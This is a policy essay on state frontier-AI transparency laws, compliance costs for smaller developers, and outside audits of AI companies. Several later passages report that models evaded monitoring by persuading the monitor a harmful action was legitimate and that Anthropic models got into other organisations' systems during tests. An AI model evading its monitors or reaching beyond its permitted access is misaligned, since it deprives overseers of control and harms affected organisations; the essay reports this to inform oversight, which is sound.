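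The safest count of developers over both the revenue and computing thresholds in December 2026 is probably five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as five of the top frontier developers. All five have enough revenue, and their newer models have very likely passed the computing threshold. The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that pace, Meta would have gone from 52% of the threshold to the threshold itself in about five months. Mistral would have needed about a year, although a smaller company may not be able to keep up that pace.

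### What compliance costs compared with a training run

Companies and critics who complain about compliance costs tend to call them substantial without giving a figure. A more useful test is how high the costs would have to be to keep out a serious challenger.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $50 million, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $55 million and $140 million at the same price per operation. The vetoed SB 1047 paired the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost threshold of $100 million, which is within that range.

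The next table compares three hypothetical levels of extra spending with a $100 million training run and with the revenue of a company just over the threshold. It assumes each employee costs $400,000 a year.

| Extra work because of the law | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 employees and $200,000 of outside advice | $1 million | 0.2% | 1% |
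| 10 employees and $1 million of outside advice | $5 million | 1% | 5% |
| 40 employees and $4 million of outside advice | $20 million | 4% | 20% |

The $5 million case comes to between 4 and 9 percent of the cost of the training run, depending on the estimate of that cost. A company would notice the expense but would hardly abandon a frontier model over it. The $20 million case might make a company hesitate, but it would require 40 people whom the company would not otherwise have hired.

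Even these shares probably overstate the barrier. A developer pays for much more than one training run, including failed experiments, salaries and the computers that serve its customers. It would also have done some safety testing without the law, so only the additional testing counts as a cost of the law. The paperwork may be fairly cheap, since METR offers free example frameworks, including one for "pre-frontier" developers (METR's *Published company policies*).

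Some much smaller companies have written such documents without being legally required to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses. These examples are only weak evidence about the cost of full compliance, because a voluntary policy can cover less than a legally required one and nobody can fine the company for breaking it.

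Delaying a release could cost a company more than employing compliance staff. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to raise its sales by half, holding the model back for a week would cost it about $4.8 million in sales, nearly as much as the ten-person compliance team costs in a year. SB 53 doesn't require approval before release, so a prepared company shouldn't lose that week, though it might under a licensing rule.

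The price of computing power is a bigger obstacle to new developers than the disclosure laws, because a company that can raise enough money for the hardware can also afford a compliance team. Epoch AI's median forecast was that the hardware for the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2030. Its conservative forecast, in which AI progress disappoints, was $30 billion.

### The "Little Tech" objection

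Andreessen Horowitz uses the term "Little Tech" for start-ups that compete with the technology giants. It argues that a founder with a few engineers and no legal department must spend scarce time on rules that a giant can hand to an existing team. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites Stigler in making the general economic case that complex regulation works as a "protective moat" around established businesses. The Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint about SB 53.

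These objections are persuasive against rules that apply to everyone, but much weaker against SB 53 because of its thresholds. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* concludes that California's thresholds will not hold back smaller developers. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), also thinks the laws' narrow scope addresses the critics' objections.

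Some free-market advocates who are usually wary of regulation also support the law's narrow scope. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiments because it requires disclosure instead of approval or fixed technical standards. But it warns that the quarterly summaries could become paperwork that doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the risks. In that case, the money spent on them would be wasted, though the amount would be small.

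The narrow scope doesn't fully answer the objection for a start-up that wants to become the next OpenAI, because it hopes to cross both thresholds. It will probably cross the computing threshold first, since it has to train a model before it can sell it. It will then have only the lighter duties until its revenue reaches $500 million, which gives it time to grow. But from 2028, Illinois will give it 90 days to hire an auditor once it becomes a large developer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The start-up may then have to compete with bigger rivals for the few qualified auditors.

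### How the burden could grow

A fixed computing threshold covers more models every year. In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528). The count in May 2026 was three, so the forecast may have been too high, or developers may have become too secretive for outsiders to estimate their computing power.

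A developer can have several qualifying models, so the number of developers need not rise as much as the number of models. If each developer had five qualifying models, 200 models would come from 40 developers, and those with revenue below $500 million would still have only the lighter duties. As training gets cheaper, small companies will depend more on the revenue threshold to spare them the heavier duties.

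Meanwhile, newcomers can build increasingly capable models without reaching the computing threshold. Reason Foundation writes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in four years. This helps newcomers but weakens oversight, because a future model could be as dangerous as one the law covers now and still be exempt.

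Legislators could update the threshold, but the new one may cover challengers sooner. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which is not close to passing, has no revenue threshold. It would cover any developer that spent $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A challenger that spent $150 million on one training run and sold $20 million of services would have at most the lighter duties in California, but Michigan would impose all its duties, including an outside audit.

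The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also has a spending threshold, but it would let an official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, without waiting for Congress (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026)). That power could keep the law from covering a growing number of ordinary models.

Lawyers disagree about how hard it is to comply with several state laws at once. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonized, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right. The different reporting deadlines should cause little difficulty, because a company that prepares every report within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Separate registrations, fees and audits are harder to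 combine. The Daily Herald reports that the Illinois fees are proportional, which should help smaller companies if the state bases them on company size.

Private demands for disclosure could matter more than any of these changes, because they have no exemption for small companies. Brookings expects risk assessments and transparency reports to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. An insurer might ask for them too. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in revenue spends $200,000 on documents for a bank that wants to use its model. That is 4 percent of its revenue. A company that has just become a large developer, with $500 million in revenue, would spend 1 percent if its documents cost $5 million.

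A start-up that builds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model could avoid much of this expense by giving the bank its supplier's report, while one that trained its own model would have to write the report itself. The law could therefore help the leading developers sell to start-ups that might otherwise have built competing models. But some investors now treat good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow, so the documents could also help a start-up raise money.

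### Developers that publish their models

An *open-weight* developer publishes a model's weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model and cut off those who abuse it. An open-weight developer can do this only for copies it runs itself, which makes some duties much harder for it to meet than others.

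| Duty | Developer that keeps its weights private | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe tests done before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Report incidents it learns about | Has much of the evidence in its own logs | Often depends on users, researchers or journalists |
| Monitor use after release | Can comply, at a cost | Cannot monitor downloaded copies |
| Shut the model down | Can comply | Cannot shut down downloaded copies |

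SB 53 imposes the duties in the first two rows but not the last two, so complying costs an open-weight developer little more than it costs its competitors. Officials also learn less about open models under the law, because a developer may never hear about a crime someone committed with a downloaded copy.

Stricter rules could hurt open-weight developers badly. CSIS notes that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 was among its most controversial provisions, and that the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left it out. Newsom's November 2026 proposals would revive the requirement by letting officials order a shutdown in an emergency. Open-weight developers could comply if the rule covered only the copies they control, but they would have to stop publishing their weights if it covered every copy.

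Driving out open-weight developers would remove an important source of competition. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, open-weight models were only six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in October 2026. The best open-weight model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. A short gap helps start-ups that build on open models, but it also means dangerous abilities soon become available to people nobody can monitor. So a rule that burdens open-weight developers could have a safety purpose and still protect the leading companies.

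Start-ups that adapt open models may face legal uncertainty. JD Supra's *California SB 53* tells companies to list the models they have trained, fine-tuned or modified, and to estimate the cumulative computing power used. If a court counted the original developer's training run towards a small start-up's total, the start-up could become a frontier developer by making a minor change to a very large model. It would have only the lighter duties, but it might have to report incidents involving a model whose training it knew little about.

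### When disclosure gives away a secret

A disclosure rule can also hurt a challenger by making it reveal information a richer rival can copy. Elon Musk's xAI makes this argument against another California law, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It has no computing or revenue threshold, so it covers many companies that SB 53 does not.

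The summary must cover, among other topics, the data's sources, owners and approximate size, as well as when the developer collected the data, whether they bought or licensed it, and how they modified it. xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025 and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company also said the law would give its rivals an unfair advantage.

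The argument makes economic sense. Suppose a small developer discovers a source of data that cuts training costs by 10 percent, saving it $8 million on an $80 million training run. A rival that spends $1 billion on a run would save $100 million by copying the discovery. The secret is worth more than 12 times as much to the larger company, which can also afford to use it sooner.

But the leading developers have to publish summaries too, and newcomers can learn from theirs. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, calls transparency a prerequisite for competition and says it can help identify market concentration. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argues that such laws can disrupt the large companies' "information monopolies". Which effect is stronger depends on who has the more valuable secrets. Disclosure could hurt a newcomer with one clever idea but help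 one that is trying to catch up.

The level of detail matters even more. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model on her drawings. She might learn from a summary where the data came from and when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works. A summary that vague probably wouldn't let a rival reproduce the data either, though the name of an obscure supplier could be enough for the rival to place an order.

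In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general, because it hadn't shown how its data differed from its competitors'. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of their training data without apparent difficulty. Their example undercuts the claim that nobody can comply safely, but it is weaker evidence about a challenger whose data really is unusual.

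xAI is also an odd stand-in for a small challenger. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026 in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion, according to a source cited in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The brief compares AB 2013's summaries to an ingredient label and points out that developers don't have to hand over their datasets or source code.

On appeal, California argues that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it makes companies give facts that help consumers choose between AI models (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The judges cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.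 The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

A win for xAI could affect much more than training-data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply the strictest free-speech test, which few laws survive. A broad free-speech ruling could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A trade-secret ruling would threaten those laws less, partly because SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets. But those redactions could also hide a leading developer's safety problems, and Winshell notes that the state has no authority to review the redactions.

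### What the market data can show

Nobody can yet isolate the effect of the disclosure laws from figures on new companies, funding or closures. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not started. Over the same period, changes in the price of computing power, investors' confidence and the quality of rival models could each have affected a start-up's prospects far more than a reporting duty. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because a developer anywhere in the world may want to sell its model in California.

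Looking for companies bunched just below a threshold worked for accounting rules, but it would be hard to do here. If a developer stopped a training run at 0.9 times the computing threshold, a typical error in Epoch AI's benchmark method could put the estimate anywhere from 0.4 to 2 times the threshold, so nobody could tell from it whether the developer had avoided the law. Many AI start-ups also keep their revenue private, which makes bunching below $500 million difficult to see.

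Few companies are near the thresholds, so a state could ask each of them how the law affects it. The state could require every developer with revenue between, say, $250 million and $1 billion to report what it spends on compliance, how much of that it would have spent anyway, and whether it changed a training run or a sale because of the law. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, so officials would need payroll records and invoices to check the answers.

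## Can outside auditors make self-disclosure reliable?

An outside auditor can compare a company's report with records that the public never sees. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India, where audits were almost worthless under the ordinary system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors.

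### Factory audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat made many factories hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

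- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the real cost of taking the measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, again chosen at random.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an invented number would help the factory most.

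Out of 100 factories, then, 93 would pass the audit. Even if all 7 that failed had violations, 52 of the 93 that passed would have them too. A clean audit lowered the chance of a violation only from 59 percent to 56 percent. In Norway, an importer's clean self-report lowered it from 54 percent to 34 percent. The industries and rules were different, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that an outside audit makes a report more reliable.

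Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest or skilful people. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest amount on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

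The experiment can't show which change improved the audits, because no factory got only one of them. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the factory, but on their own they gave the auditor no reason to do the job properly, since anyone on a flat fee can save money by making up a reading instead of taking one. The repeat measurements made that risky. A government that copied only the random assignment might therefore improve its audits much less than Gujarat did.

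The repeat measurements, in which an engineer puts a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, are also the hardest part to copy for AI, because two competent evaluators can examine the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Who hires AI auditors and what they can see

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit. The developer will hire the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. California legislators have considered two ways of supervising auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct, but it would not have assigned auditors to companies. California's November 2026 recommendations would make independent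 testing compulsory, but they are not yet law.

The federal arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will be in place before they have settled standards to audit against.

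Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from the nonprofit METR access like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares some of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
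|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, and METR can dispute the removals in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | What it needs for a narrow review of biological and chemical weapons risk | Only what Anthropic approves |
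| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Agreed models, data and time periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave | An independent assessment of those tests |

In every case the company chose the evaluator, and it also has the final say over much of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it may remove (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). These terms are less restrictive than what the companies first wanted. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level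 access in AI safety push*).

OpenAI's scheme gives evaluators less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but doesn't think the scheme meets Altman's pledge.

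Auditors are also funded in different ways. METR takes no cash from AI companies. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, although it thinks the money should eventually come from the government or a fund with several contributors, as 春夏冬 also reports. That arrangement would be close to Gujarat's central fund, but neither source of money exists yet.

None of these evaluators can order a company to do anything, and their agreements don't make a state office the main reader of their work. That seems a missed opportunity, because a state office could receive the full reports in confidence while the public gets edited ones. Anthropic removes material mainly to keep it from rivals and people with bad intentions, which is no reason to withhold it from a state office. The office would have to protect what it received, because access makes an evaluator a target. METR (2026)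 disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports assessing how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

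METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report. It agreed only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report did not adequately support it. A state official who had only that report would have struggled to tell whether to believe the conclusion.

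The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions when a lot was at stake. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote it from the internal version of the August report, before METR got its employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

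Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July, the date the report covered. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked well. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Why the risk is low matters to a regulator, because good safeguards may keep it low for a while, but if the models are just too weak to do much harm, the risk grows as they improve.

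Anthropic had cut some examples of worrying model behaviour, and of how its monitoring had responded, from the public version but kept them in the internal one. Based on these examples, METR's reviewers judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld. They also found that Anthropic's test of whether models could evade monitoring left out some methods, such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such methods in real incidents.

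METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then and that Anthropic's report had understated the speedup in research.

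Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence. However, Anthropic said it based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

The public can't check METR's reasoning on the most important question. In its separate assessment of how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic, METR said that it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR said readers therefore have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

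An outside reviewer can also help before reading anything. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which they had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records to give METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Preparing for a reviewer led Anthropic to check its own work, much as Massachusetts water suppliers may have improved their procedures while preparing reports for customers.

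The reviews were slow relative to the pace of AI progress. METR published them 97 and 113 days after the date the August report covered, and it estimates that AI time horizons double about every 110 days. Employee-like access should shorten the delay because the evaluators won't have to wait for a finished report.

In its reviews, METR judges an argument, whereas an accountant can test a company's books against settled rules. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra's reasons are that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that someone could verify. These gaps are a good reason to start with narrower claims that an auditor can settle, such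 as whether a company ran the tests it promised or what share of its agents' activity it monitors.

### Can the auditors be independent?

David Sacks, who accused the leading AI companies of forming a cartel, also says METR depends on those companies or their funders. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the case in detail. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. An accounting firm with ties like these to a client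 would probably have to turn down the audit.

METR's published work is the best reply. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, corrected its figures and questioned whether the company had already crossed its own threshold. An organisation that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written those reviews. METR also depends less on any one source of money than it did. Its *Updates* records that it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

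That reply is limited because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews. Someone who suspects bias could say that friendly reviewers criticise the argument but accept the conclusion. Nobody has repeated METR's work on the same evidence, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so readers can't tell whether that happened here.

An evaluator may lack independence even if the company doesn't pay it. The auditors in Gujarat skewed their readings because an honest one could lose them a client. METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it does need Anthropic's permission for access, which Gyges argues the company can withdraw whenever it likes. An evaluator that fears losing access has much the same reason for caution as an auditor who fears losing a fee.

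A law could address most of these problems by making access compulsory and letting a state office choose the evaluator. There are too few qualified groups for random selection to help much, but the office could rotate them or ask two to answer the same question separately. OpenAI's scheme may produce such a comparison by accident, since METR and Apollo Research will both examine whether its models behave as intended. If their answers differ a lot, officials will learn how far to trust either one.

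### Too few people, legal shields and cost

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks, but Krell notes that those banks get larger teams whose staff rotate. According to Gyges, METR has only about 35 employees.

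The main difficulty is finding enough evaluators who understand frontier models and don't already work for the companies, rather than paying them. Six evaluators for each of eight companies would be 48 people, who would cost about $19 million a year at $400,000 each. A small team can still do useful work if it picks what to examine. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Krell's worry about unexamined areas is more serious when the company decides where the team looks.

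Audits can also help protect developers from liability. Early versions of SB 813 would have helped certified developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposes giving developers that submit to private certification some protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Supporters see this protection as a way to get companies to join a voluntary scheme. It might work, and it would also give companies less reason to hide bad news from their auditors.

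But this protection would also cover developers that passed inaccurate audits. If Gujarat had given immunity to every factory that passed under the old system, more than half of those factories would have been breaking the limit for soot and dust. A safer rule would let a developer use an audit as evidence of care unless it had kept relevant facts from the auditor. Regulators would also need some evidence that the audits were accurate before certification, and they have very little now.

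The remaining objection is the fixed cost, which is hardest on companies just over the revenue threshold. A six-person team at $400,000 per person would cost such a company $2.4 million a year, or about 0.5 percent of revenue. The company's staff would also have to answer questions. For its pilot review at Anthropic, SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months.

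A central fund could also help. Suppose eight companies had combined revenue of $200 billion and shared the $19 million bill in proportion to revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay about $48,000 for its evaluators instead of $2.4 million. The leading companies would pay for most of the system, so a leading company that supports audits mainly to burden its rivals would have reason to oppose the fund.

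### Auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers

A company can't choose or dismiss a government inspector as it can a private auditor, and the inspector's agency may be able to order the company to fix any problems the inspector finds. Government inspectors usually have less expertise, but a state can partly make up for this by hiring evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research to work under its authority.

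More inspections don't always help much. The economists who ran the Gujarat audit experiment also doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories there, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had already been concentrating on the factories they suspected most, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators. Random checks are good for measuring how honest a group of reports is, but inspectors who follow up warning signs may be better at catching the worst offenders.

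Employees often know where to look. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. These figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered and those that an auditor's presence prevented. But they suggest that a system relying on auditors alone would miss a lot.

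Whistleblowers suffer serious consequences for speaking up, and each may see only part of the company. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned before publicly criticising the company's safety culture (thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His account is valuable because he helped write the documents that outsiders rely on. Still, officials can't control when an insider resigns, and one person's account of a company's culture is harder to verify than a log file.

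Auditors and employees can do more together. An engineer can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, and the evaluator can confirm the engineer's account without naming the engineer. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under OpenAI's terms, if an employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an engineer with a warning about the company may not want the company to arrange the meeting.
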